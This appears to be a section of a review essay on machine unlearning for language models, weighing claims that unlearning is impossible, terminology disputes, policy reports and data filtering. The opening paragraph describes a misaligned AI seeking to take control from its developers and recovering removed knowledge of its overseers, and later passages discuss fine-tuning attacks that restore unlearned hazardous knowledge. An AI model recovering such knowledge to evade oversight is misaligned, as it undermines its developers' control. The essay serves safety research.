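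Unlike most of the people who cite him, Roger wants to use unlearning to make it harder for a misaligned AI system to take control from its developers. He would remove what the system knows about virology, the company that runs it, or how its overseers might catch it. In this scenario, the model itself would have to recover the information while pursuing a goal of its own, with no outsider fine-tuning it. None of the attacks in the earlier sections directly measured whether a model could do this.

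### Who says that unlearning is impossible

None of the passages compared here says that removing knowledge from a trained model is unconditionally impossible. Roger uses the word "impossible" but disagrees with it. Feng and colleagues write that successful unlearning "may be impossible" if the forget set and retain set are not independent, since removing one would then damage the other. Yu, He and colleagues use "impossibility" in their title to mean that unlearning cannot match a retrained model under particular restrictions. The researcher who reflected on the distillation experiments made a strong but narrower claim, that unlearning probably could not be robust while using little compute.

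Shankar and colleagues come closest in substance. They describe the weakness of current unlearning as "a structural property of the optimization approach", and support this with an argument about probabilities. A language model's probabilities for all possible replies $y$ to a prompt $x$ add up to one:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 1.$$

If unlearning lowers the probability of a forbidden answer by $\delta$, the probabilities of other replies must rise by a total of $\delta$. Some of those replies will be paraphrases of the forbidden answer, so the knowledge leaks in different words. Shankar and colleagues call this a mathematical consequence of the model's design.

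The first step is correct, but the equation does not determine which replies gain probability. Paraphrases could receive all of $\delta$ or almost none of it. A model retrained without the forget set has the same design and satisfies the same equation, yet it can still lack the answer. The argument identifies a real weakness in training that only lowers the probability of one answer and does not control which replies gain it. It does not show that every method of this kind must fail, and elsewhere Shankar and colleagues call true forgetting an open challenge.

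Earlier writers were imprecise in ways that favored optimism about unlearning. Stephen Casper posted *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* in 2023, before the attack papers came out. In the opening summary, he writes that research on this kind of unlearning "may be important, tractable, and neglected". A passage that one commenter quotes is less hedged, saying that the research "seems important" and is "very neglected and tractable". Another commenter doubted that academic researchers would take up the problem on their own, because they mostly studied how to delete individual records. Hazardous knowledge can come from many documents that are each harmless, and it was unclear how much of it could be removed without damaging ordinary abilities. Casper later co-wrote several of the papers that tested unlearning and found it inadequate.

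### Whether the word itself is the problem

Yoon and colleagues think much of the confusion comes from the term. They want to reserve "machine unlearning" for the classical goal of matching a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. WMDP measures whether a developer has suppressed a capability. By their definition this is not unlearning, because nobody can list the training data that gave a model its knowledge of biology. They would describe NPO as output suppression and RMU as obfuscation.

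Their strongest reason is that the two goals can conflict. Suppose a company trains a model on someone else's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to make the model unlearn it. The model could pass a simple test by refusing the original questions, but the data would still influence it if it solved other hard problems because of what it learned from that data. The company would have to remove that skill too, unless a model retrained without the data would also have it.

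The classical standard is less useful for hazardous knowledge, because even a retrained model may have learned the same facts from other documents. If the goal is, for example, to make a model forget how to make a bomb, someone also has to decide how much ordinary chemistry it should lose, and that can't be determined by comparing it with a retrained model.

Stricter terms would help readers see which standard a method has failed, but they would not have prevented most of the errors above, which concern access, budgets and numbers. Calling RMU "obfuscation" is reasonable after so many successful attacks, but applying the word to every method that changes internal activations would assume that they all hide information rather than remove it, which has to be tested by experiment. Xiao and colleagues' method also changes activations, and how much information it leaves behind is still an open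 question.

### Policy reports and developers

Policy writers have mostly made more cautious claims than "unlearning is impossible". The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, published in May 2024, described unlearning as a way to remove capabilities that could help people make weapons. It also warned that the methods often fail to work robustly and may damage knowledge worth keeping. The warning was reasonable, but the evidence for it was fairly thin because most of the attack papers came later that year. The report gives none of the five conditions, which is to be expected since it covers all of AI safety.

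In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), Barez and colleagues argue that unlearning cannot be a comprehensive solution for AI safety. Much of their argument concerns knowledge that has both good and bad uses, and models that combine harmless facts for harmful ends. These problems would remain even if a method removed its target perfectly, so the paper is poor support for the claim that current methods leave information in the weights. It is equally poor support for the claim that unlearning is worthless, since a partial safeguard can still be useful.

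Developers have also turned to filtering the training data. In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a set of open-weight models, after filtering hazardous biological material from their pretraining data, and Anthropic reported experiments with filtering weapons-related material. These choices show what a company was willing to try on a model it had yet to train, not whether unlearning works. Filtering is no use for a model that already exists.

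Roger points out that filtering also has problems. The filter has to remove enough data that a large model cannot guess the missing facts, without harming the model's knowledge of related subjects that the developer wants to keep. The developer also has to get the filter right the first time, because experiments on small models only partly predict how a large one will turn out.

### When a short summary is fair

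For someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights, "fine-tuning undoes current unlearning" is a reasonable summary of the attacks on widely used methods. An attacker with the weights can use whichever attack works best, so the differences between RMU and NPO matter less, and the conditions omitted from the summary would rarely change the decision.

The same sentence, "unlearning doesn't work", can mislead a company that keeps its weights private and offers no fine-tuning. Its attackers can only send prompts, and in most of the tests prompts recovered very little from models unlearned with RMU. The company needs to know which attacks its users could carry out, and the sentence leaves that out.

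Summaries of this kind also go out of date. The claim that unlearning is impossible arose from work on methods from 2023 and 2024, and new methods keep appearing. CIR and MCU resist retraining much better than RMU does, although no other team has yet confirmed the results for MCU. Adding a date and the names of the methods takes about five words and keeps a summary accurate for longer.
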